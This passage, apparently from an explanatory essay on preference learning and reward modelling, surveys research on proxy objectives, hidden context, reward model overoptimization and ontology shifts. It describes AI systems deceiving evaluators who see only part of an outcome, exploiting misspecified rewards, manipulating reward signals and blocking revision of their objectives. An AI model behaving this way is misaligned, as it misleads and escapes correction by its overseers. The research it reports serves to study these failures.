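The learner's score can never exceed 2, but true utility can fall without limit. By the last row, the learner is giving up a huge amount of the third attribute for almost no gain in its score.

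### Holding things constant and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model help. One is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. In the budget example, it could then move money between roads and schools but not take any from the clinic, so any gain in its score would be a real gain. But it is hard to get a robot to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them for it.

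The other is to let people revise the proxy regularly. This isn't enough alone, because a robot could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute before the first revision for a tiny gain in its score. In that worst case, people can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, reducing one attribute only to increase another. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the margin, small changes then increase true utility. People can keep increasing it by updating the proxy before the robot's changes start to reduce it.

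Combining the two changes leads to the best state. At each step, people tell the robot to trade between the attribute that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least, and to hold everything else constant. Suppose the town starts with $6 million for roads, $2 million for schools and $1 million for the clinic, giving a utility of 4.86. Trading between roads and the clinic gives each $3.5 million and raises utility to 5.16. Trading between roads and schools then raises it to 5.19, and further rounds approach the maximum of 5.20.

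To give these instructions, people have to know which attribute matters most and which matters least, including attributes that haven't been described to the robot. This model assumes that people know everything they care about but can't tell the robot all of it at once. That may be true of a town budget, but for complete states of the world, people may not know what is missing, so they would have to notice the harm before they could revise the objective.

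### Do real systems meet the conditions?

Diminishing returns are common, and many things people care about compete for money, land or attention. The assumption that every attribute competes with every other is less realistic. Some omitted attributes help produce the listed ones, and these are the safest to omit. For example, closing the clinic might leave the town with too few healthy teachers and road workers, in which case a system focused on roads and schools would have a reason to keep it open. But it would have no reason to provide care that made patients more comfortable without returning them to work.

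The assumption of complete optimisation fits a film recommender poorly, because its catalogue usually limits the harm it can do. The assumption fits better the more of the world a system can change. The main theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, but companies revise their systems' objectives. Revision protects people well when harm appears gradually and can still be reversed, but poorly when harm is sudden or hidden, or when the system can prevent people from changing its objective.

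*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Its model covers any fixed objective that rates outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants, even one that includes every attribute. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so a million choices provide at most a million.

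Under their conditions, ignorant behaviour is fairly safe but skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent one pursuing a random objective might make the world unlivable. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. This resembles stopping the budget learner when it reaches 5.20, though someone would need to know when to stop.

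### When the missing information is about the judge

A description can also omit something about the people who make the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the learned utility function. If a company pools answers from thousands of people without recording who gave them, each person's identity is hidden context.

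Suppose a town can afford a bridge, a bus service or a clinic. Three groups assign them these utilities:

| Group | Share of residents | Bridge | Bus | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 55% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| People without cars | 25% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| People with long-term illnesses | 20% | 1 | 2 | 20 |

If everyone chooses what they prefer, the bridge wins 55% of its comparisons with the bus and 55% with the clinic. The bus beats the clinic 80% of the time. The average share of comparisons that each option wins is therefore

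- bridge: (55 + 55) / 2 = 55%
- bus: (45 + 80) / 2 = 62.5%
- clinic: (45 + 20) / 2 = 32.5%.

When every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model still ranks options by their wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context this ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its position on each ballot. The learner would choose the bus, although a majority prefers the bridge to either alternative. A learner that maximised average utility would choose the clinic, which averages 5.05, compared with 2.25 for the bus and 2.10 for the bridge.

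No amount of comparison data could correct this. If people with long-term illnesses valued the clinic at 3 instead of 20, they would give the same answers, but the clinic's average utility would be 1.65, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons when there is hidden context. Standard preference learning recovers that order if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. It fails here because the clinic matters far more to some people than to others.

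Like other voting rules, the Borda count also gives people reasons to misstate their preferences. Suppose that commuters who want the bridge, making up 30% of the town, falsely ranked the clinic above the bus. The bus would fall to 47.5% and the clinic would rise to 47.5%, so the bridge would win with 55%.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of utilities for each option. One version of their method estimates a mean and a variance. An option that some people love and others dislike gets a high variance, which designers can treat as a sign that the description may be missing something relevant.

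Researchers used a dataset of chatbot answers to test whether a method could detect missing information without being given that information. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the combined data didn't include which standard each rater had used. For models trained on a single standard, differences between the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. For the model trained on the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, which indicated that something was missing.

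Such a warning can make a system more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and checked whether each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. Another model estimated a range of utilities for each answer and scored the answer near the bottom of that range. It preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness (66.2% compared with 68.2%). When the same model used average scores, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from using the low scores.

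The method works only if the missing information makes people's answers inconsistent. If no rater thinks about an attribute, their answers won't vary because of it, and the learner can be confidently wrong. Designers still have to decide how to handle disagreement, because being cautious would mean rejecting the clinic if some people loved it and others strongly disliked it.

### When the judge can't see what happened

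People can also misjudge an outcome because they see only part of it. In an example from Soares, a person asks an AI system to take a friend into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the person's life. If the system reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the person trusts it, the person may prefer the second outcome.

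Suppose her utility is 10 if the friend is safe and −20 if the friend is abandoned, and the savings add 2. When the system reports that the friend is safe, she is 99% sure that the report is true. She then estimates the expected utility of the safe plan as 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7, and that of abandoning the friend as 11.7. The true utilities are 10 and −18, but her feedback would teach the system to abandon the friend. She would prefer the safe plan only if the unexplained savings raised her doubt about the report from 1% to about 8%.

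*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in RLHF. In its model, a person sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares options by their expected utility under that belief. If the learner assumes she saw everything, it learns how good a course of events looks to her instead of how good it is.

They prove a theorem for cases in which each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that looks best but isn't best with one that is best but doesn't look best. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show at least one of two faults:

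- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate its results by more, and it looks better overall.
- Overjustification: people underestimate its results by less, but the results are actually worse.

Abandoning the friend is an example of deceptive inflation. A system that spent the friend's food money on daily photographs proving that the friend was safe would show overjustification. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

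A learner might do better if it knew what people could see and what they believed. Lang and colleagues show exactly what would remain unknown. Two utility functions produce the same feedback if, apart from a constant, the difference between them averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes. For example, utilities of 9 for a safe friend and 79 for an abandoned one would also give the "safe" report a value of 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 79 = 9.7. If she judged only that kind of report, a learner could not rule out that she wanted her friend abandoned. Her feedback on other reports, which she trusted to different degrees, could rule it out.

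In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues of an AI system installing software, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the simulated person's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the feedback does determine the utilities, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. This is more encouraging than the results on small errors in choice models, but someone still has to specify the beliefs. Lang and colleagues point out that nobody forms beliefs about an entire complex environment, and suggest modelling people's beliefs about the features that matter to them. Applying this to world-states would require the list of features that the learner is missing.

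There is some evidence that this happens outside toy examples. In an early experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. Lang and colleagues also cite two 2024 papers, one led by Denison and the other by Wen, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time. One remedy is to combine many quick judgements with a few based on a full inspection. That is possible for a software installation, but nobody can fully inspect the long-term results of a new constitution.

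### Learning from how people have arranged the world

People may already have revealed the preferences they forget to mention. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

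The algorithm starts with candidate weights for each attribute, such as a penalty for broken vases. It uses a Boltzmann-rational model to calculate how Alice would have behaved with those weights, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the present state. It adjusts the weights to make the present state as probable as possible, then combines them with the goal she stated.

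Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30% chance of breaking it on each trip, so it would have had a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of surviving all ten. If she did care, she would have had a 1% chance of breaking it on each trip, and it would have had about a 90% chance of surviving. The intact vase is therefore 32 times as likely if she cares about it.

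Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small simulated worlds. The table shows whether each method did what Alice really wanted.

| Task | Follow the stated goal only | Penalise any change | Penalise making states harder to reach | Infer preferences from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
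| Pick apples without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as asked | Yes | With a weak penalty | With a weak penalty | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The apple and battery tasks show the advantage of inferring preferences rather than simply avoiding change. The algorithm inferred from apples in a basket that Alice wanted more of them there. In the battery task, it inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also mistakenly inferred that she disliked batteries, because one was gone. The evidence could hardly distinguish these two explanations for the missing battery.

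The last row shows a more serious limitation. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm avoided this vase when the researchers didn't tell it where she had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it. But people have never been able to do many of the things a powerful AI system could do, so we can infer little about whether they would object from the fact that they haven't done them.

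People also benefit from conditions that they didn't create. Shah and colleagues point out that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human activity, so their algorithm would not infer that we want it. A learner that overestimated people's control over the world might make the opposite mistake and conclude that people don't mind poverty and traffic jams, which persist although few people want them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice (2020)* treats the present state as a choice from a set of possible states, so a learner has to know which other states people could have brought about.

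The algorithm also needs to know how the world works and which features to consider. The researchers had put "number of broken vases" on its list, so it only had to infer the weight. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by having the program learn its own features and a model for simulating actions backwards in time. The program could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This is progress towards more complicated settings, but features useful for reproducing a movement may not include what people value about a society.

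### Finding out what is missing

Soares suggested that a safe learner should notice when its data contain no information about a potentially important dimension, and ask people about it. He considered a system trained only on examples of real, happy people. The data don't show whether the system should also value human-shaped machines that imitate happiness, because nobody thought to include any. Soares considered how to identify such gaps an open problem.

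If an attribute is already in the system's description, a program can easily check whether it never varied in the comparisons or always varied together with another attribute. If utility is a weighted sum of a million attributes, a thousand comparisons can determine at most a thousand independent combinations of the weights, leaving at least 999,000 undetermined. The program could list these gaps, but people couldn't answer questions about all of them. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and whose programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether brains matter.

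The system therefore needs some idea of which missing attributes people are likely to care about. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or using a detailed model of people to infer that they probably care more about brains than breezes. The later methods described above help with parts of the problem, but each works only if the description already includes the attribute or people's answers show signs that it is missing.

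A dimension missing from the description altogether is harder to find. Soares recounts an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. In a simulation containing everything the designers thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On a real circuit board, it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Searching the simulation's data for gaps could not have led the designers to ask about those machines, because the simulation didn't contain them.

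## Do learned preferences hold for states unlike those compared?

Even if the description of a state includes everything people care about, a learner has comparisons between only some states and must estimate scores for the rest. Film recommenders have the same problem, but next year's films will be much like this year's. A system that searches for the best world it can bring about may well choose one unlike any that people have compared, because familiar states are unlikely to have the highest scores.

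### Attributes that vary together

A resident compares towns described by two scores, one for income and one for health. In every pair, the richer town is also healthier by the same number of points. She cares only about health, and her utility is 2 × health.

The learner models her utility as a × income + b × health and estimates the weights a and b. In every comparison, the options differ by as many points in income as in health, so her answers depend only on a + b. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 predict her answers equally well. But a plan that raised income by 10 points and lowered health by 5 would change her utility by +20, +5 or −10, depending on which weights were right.

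*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses reward models of this type, in which utility is a weighted sum of d known attributes and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It shows that after n comparisons, the error in the best-fitting weights is at most about a constant times √(d/n), so halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons.

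This guarantee uses a particular measure of error:

error² = average, over the compared pairs, of (learned utility gap − true utility gap)²

By this measure, weights of 2 and 0 have no error in the example, since they give the right utility gap for every pair of towns the resident compared. The guarantee covers only the directions in which the compared options differed, and none of her pairs involved giving up health for income.

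In real data, attributes rarely vary together perfectly. If the differences in income and health had a correlation of 0.99, the learner could eventually separate their weights, a and b, but it would need roughly 200 times as many comparisons to estimate a − b as precisely as a + b.

The constant in the bound also grows quickly with the size of the utilities. If utilities can be as large as 5 instead of 1, the bound on the error is about 30 times as large. As in the epidemic example, near-certain choices contain little information about the size of a gap.

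A learner can reduce these problems by choosing its questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing options whose differences the earlier data covered poorly. Here, that would mean asking the resident to compare a rich, unhealthy town with a poor, healthy one. The learner would find out more about the trade-off between wealth and health from a few such answers than from thousands of ordinary comparisons. A researcher can easily invent these towns, but getting reliable answers about societies unlike any the resident has known is harder.

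### Low average error and a bad choice

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons from the same source as its training data, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a system optimising the model will behave well.

If a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly and overrates the other by 10 points, its average error is only 0.01 points, and someone using it to choose between two random answers would rarely choose the worse one. But if a system generates 5,000 answers and picks the highest-scoring one, there is a 99% chance that at least one answer is overrated. If one is, and the true differences in quality are much smaller than 10 points, the system will pick an overrated answer.

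Low average error is enough when the optimised system's answers stay close to the test data. If no type of answer is more than C times as common in the system's output as in the test data, the model's average error on that output is at most C times its test error. For a system that picks the better of two random answers, C is at most 2, so a test error of 0.01 guarantees an average error of at most 0.02. For a system that picks the best of 5,000, C can be as high as 5,000, which makes the guarantee useless. If the system produces something that never appears in the test data, no value of C is large enough.

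More comparisons don't necessarily help either. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which a learner using the best-fitting weights picks an option that is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best one, however much data it has.

In a simpler example, options A, B and C have true utilities of 1, 0 and −1. People compare A with B thousands of times but B with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the best-fitting score for C is as high as the model allows, because C has never lost. The learner then chooses C, which is 2 points worse than A. The learner's average loss is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and further comparisons of A with B will not reduce it.

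Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means scoring each option near the bottom of its plausible range instead of at its best estimate. C has been compared only once, so its plausible range is very wide and a pessimistic learner chooses A. In their four-option case, the loss from pessimistic choices shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

However, their general guarantee requires data that cover the best option well. If C had been the best option, a pessimistic learner would probably still have chosen A. A pessimistic system choosing between world-states would similarly stay near states that people had compared. This would protect people from states scored too high by mistake, but it would also rule out many unfamiliar improvements, which are a large part of the reason to want such a system.

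### What happens when a chatbot optimises a reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

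They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy using reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF, and separately using best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original chatbot using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

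- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β depend on the proxy. With a higher α, the gold score improves faster at first, and with a higher β, the proxy's mistakes do damage sooner. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling raises the gold score to a peak of 1.25 when n is about 1,400. The gold score then falls, returning to the original chatbot's level at d = 5. In the experiments, the proxy's own score kept rising while the gold score fell, so the decline could not be detected from the proxy score alone.

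Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This makes it unlikely that the formula only fits the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies were more robust. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more data raised the gold scores and reduced the damage from optimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

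Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score would still rise, but only half as fast as the proxy's. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data, and the proxy is less reliable on such answers.

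A common remedy is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and train a new proxy on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 5.4 to 8.2. This requires someone who can judge the new answers in each round. People can often judge chatbot answers, but they may not be able to judge world-states, especially if the system has to create the states before anyone can inspect them.

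The experiment leaves out some difficulties a real system would face. The gold scores came from a neural network of the same general type as the proxies, which may have made them easier to imitate than human judgements. The experiment also had no gap between the labels and what people really wanted. Gao and colleagues add that their chatbots were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for systems that are.

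*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem therefore persists without a reward model. Quality here means how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for the effect of data that Gao and colleagues had been unable to pin down. In their theory, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and provides no information about any others. The best of N such answers is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) better than a typical one. It follows that the gain from optimisation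 is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request.

The logarithm makes extra data much less valuable. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴). Designers should also increase the amount of optimisation they allow only slowly as they collect data, since K needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of M.

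Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that optimisation reached with each proxy. The curve a + b√(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores when labels always matched the gold scores, and about 95% to 96% when labels included random errors. For the smallest proxies, ln M without the square root fitted about as well.

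This experiment used no human labels either. The close fit doesn't confirm the theory behind the formula, which assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared. The researchers tested the proxies on requests outside the training data, so the proxies must have learned something that carried over to new answers.

### Learning the wrong cause

Longer chatbot answers are often better because they contain more information. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length itself, and a chatbot optimised against it will write longer answers without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. They had seen optimised chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

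The earlier example of income and health has the same problem. A learner that gives income all the weight correctly predicts which towns the resident prefers, but for the wrong reason, and raising income alone would not benefit her.

Designers who know about a misleading feature can try to correct for it. The 2024 work on methods without a reward model corrected for length, but this did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did, which suggests that larger models trained on more data might avoid such mistakes without a specific correction.

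### Does scale help?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes from users. Although WorldPM stands for "world preference modeling", the models rank pieces of text, not states of the world.

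Some of what the models learned carried over surprisingly well. In an early test, the researchers trained one model on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange and another on pairs from only its mathematics board. The first model agreed with the choices of Chatbot Arena users 62.8% of the time and the second 62.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Votes on mathematical answers evidently contain information about what people want from answers in general.

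The benefit of more training data depended on the kind of judgement:

| Judgement | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Spotting answers with deliberate errors, or answers that miss the question | Models of every size improved |
| Telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, coding and science | The largest model improved on every test; the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others; the smallest improved on none |
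| Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 would prefer when there is no single correct answer | No model kept improving |

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the last result. As the models grew and were trained on more data, they relied less on length and formatting, while some of the judges still favoured longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for style, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more data still didn't help, for reasons they leave open.

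The training records also show that a model can learn to rely less on a misleading feature. StackExchange users usually prefer the longer answer. Early in training, a model correctly predicted the winner 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. With more training, its accuracy rose on pairs the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the rest. The model could learn this because its data included many pairs in which the shorter answer won. The towns example had no such exceptions, so 15 million more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

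Training a model on forum votes first can also help it learn from a smaller set of human judgements. The table shows how often the largest model chose correctly with and without this earlier training.

| Later training data | Correct code: without forum training | Correct code: with forum training | Chatbot Arena users' choices: without | Chatbot Arena users' choices: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
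| About 7,000 comparisons | 70.5% | 78.8% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 800,000 comparisons | 82.3% | 82.4% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The forum data helped most when the later data were scarce and the question had a correct answer. Choosing between a freer society and a safer one seems more like predicting which answer a person will prefer than like checking code. But the poor results on subjective judgements may partly reflect hidden context, such as whether a judge likes short or long answers.

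### Working out unknown values from known ones

People often predict one another's preferences about things neither has encountered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx observes that he has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone could guess it. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one.

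De Font-Reaulx calls the task of inferring such preferences the value generalization problem. It grows more serious as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had a chance to react to. He accepts that statistical methods work in some domains. Spotify, for example, can use his listening history and other listeners' tastes to predict whether he will like a new band. But there are no earlier cases from which to predict people's reactions to a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe.

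He argues that the problem is solvable because people value many things for the sake of other things. In his main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), meaning its value for its own sake, plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects

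Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The first bracket is the expected value, as far as x is concerned, if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. The probabilities come from the person's own beliefs about cause and effect.

Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −10 to catching the flu and 0 to avoiding it. She believes she has a 20% chance of catching it without the vaccine and a 5% chance with it. The impact of vaccination is then (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5. If a sore arm gives vaccination an intrinsic value of −0.2, its total value is 1.3, and she gets vaccinated. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would not get vaccinated.

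Suppose Miriam gets vaccinated because she dislikes the flu. A learner that treated vaccination as something she enjoys would correctly predict that she gets vaccinated this year, but it would wrongly expect her to want the vaccine even if she were immune. According to de Font-Reaulx, inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake because an ordinary utility function records how much she values an outcome but not why. A system with a model of her reasons could use her dislike of the flu to predict that she will want the vaccine, or infer that dislike from her getting vaccinated.

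This reasoning challenges an assumption behind some of the more pessimistic results. Marklund and colleagues prove that a designer must supply at least b/p bits of information, where b is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome and p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any given outcome. If b is 2 and p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2 billion bits, which would take at least 2 billion comparisons.

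The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. If de Font-Reaulx is right, that assumption is false for human values. For example, someone who knows that Miriam wants to stay healthy can predict her views on scorpions, floods and diseases that don't exist yet.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of equally valuable outcomes, in which the probability p applies to reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They doubt this helps much, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same circumstances, so a system that can't reach one outcome in a group probably can't reach the others. This is plausible if the groups are narrow. But under de Font-Reaulx's theory, very different worlds would belong to the same group if they were equally good for people's health, freedom and friendships. A system might have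 many ways of reaching such a group, and the bound would then be much lower.

### What the instrumental answer leaves open

If everything people want serves ten basic values, and a system knows how each outcome affects those values, it might have only ten weights to learn. But someone would need to provide the list of values and the causal knowledge.

De Font-Reaulx's formula takes intrinsic values as given. Work on learning value systems often starts from a list of values too. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts its definitions from a given set of values, each with a function that measures how far an option promotes it. For a traveller, one value is efficiency, which the function could measure by trip time. Travel planners can probably agree on such a short list. For world-states, a list that omitted a basic value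 would cause the same harm as any other incomplete description.

A complete list would not solve the coverage problem. Vaccines, seat belts and scorpion-free bedrooms protect both Miriam's health and her independence, so we can't infer from her choices about them how much she cares about health and how much about independence. We therefore can't predict whether she would accept a world in which machines kept her perfectly healthy but made all her decisions.

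The formula takes its causal knowledge from Miriam's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If she mistakenly thinks that the vaccine causes flu, the formula gives it a negative value, even though the vaccine would help her get what she wants. A system could use more accurate beliefs instead, but it would then be acting on what she would want if she knew more, not on what she wants now. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. With a new constitution, the system may have no accurate beliefs to substitute, because nobody knows enough about the constitution's effects.

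The formula also adds up consequences as if the value of each were independent of the rest. But the town's clinic matters less to a resident if a bridge puts a hospital within reach. A more detailed causal model could track people's health instead of the buildings, but this works only if the basic values don't interact.

The scorpion is an easy case because it threatens several things that people value and has almost no benefit for them. Anyone who knows that a person values health can predict the answer without knowing how much the person values it. Many of our confident predictions about strangers are like this, including the prediction that they don't want a catastrophe.

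A permanent ban on large gatherings is harder to judge. It might prevent most cases of flu, but it would also end concerts, weddings and political rallies. We can't tell whether Miriam would support it just from knowing that she values both health and freedom. When she was vaccinated, she accepted a sore arm to reduce her risk of flu by 15 percentage points, which shows only that she considers the flu at least 6.7 times as bad as a sore arm. To predict her view of the ban, a system would need evidence of how she weighs health against freedom, preferably from choices in which the two conflict.

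Every comparison between complete world-states depends on such weights. A complete description of a world already includes everything that happens in it, so the world has no further consequences to give it instrumental value, and the formula reduces to V = r. Causal reasoning can help a system predict that a world with more scorpions will contain more injuries, but comparing that world with another still requires weighing the injuries against everything else that differs between the two.

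## What happens to a learned preference when the description of the world changes?

Physicists once explained heat as a fluid and now explain it as the motion of molecules. A capable AI system would presumably revise its theories too, and might then change its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. If its utility function refers to something the new ontology doesn't contain, the system needs some way to decide what the function now means.

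### Diamond without atoms

In Soares's diamond example, the programmers use an atomic model of physics. They label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome gets a score of zero.

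The system wouldn't necessarily stop acting. Suppose it gives the nuclear theory a probability of 99.9% and the atomic theory 0.1%. The expected score of a plan is then

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (diamond the plan would make if the atomic theory were true)

The first term is zero for every plan, so the ranking of plans depends entirely on the atomic theory, which the system considers almost certainly false. The system would choose a plan that makes two tonnes of diamond under the atomic theory and none under the nuclear theory over a plan that makes one tonne under either theory.

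A chemist would tell the system that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. Soares calls finding such correspondences "ontology identification". He suggests that a system could keep its training data and work out again what the labels refer to whenever it finds a better model. He thinks this needs new ideas, partly because people usually describe their goals in terms of everyday objects, so the system would have to relate several levels of description.

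Even the chemist's answer doesn't settle whether radioactive diamond counts. Some carbon nuclei have eight neutrons instead of the usual six, which makes them radioactive. The atomic model didn't distinguish diamond made of this carbon from the ordinary kind, so the original data can't answer the question, even though the difference would certainly matter to a jeweller.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the system's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the system. A reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and the system may try to manipulate the signal.

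### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes a procedure for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite list of states. For every state, the model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the probability of each possible observation.

In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

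The procedure looks for two maps, one that translates each new location into probabilities over the old locations and one that translates back. To test a pair of maps, a program takes a new location and an action, translates the location into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates that result back. It then compares the answer with the new model's prediction. It runs the same test in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the robot will see. It adjusts both maps to minimize the total difference, measured by KL divergence. The utility of a new location is the average utility of the old locations it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

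The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last row is an added example, in which the robot's original preference was to stand one step from the right end.

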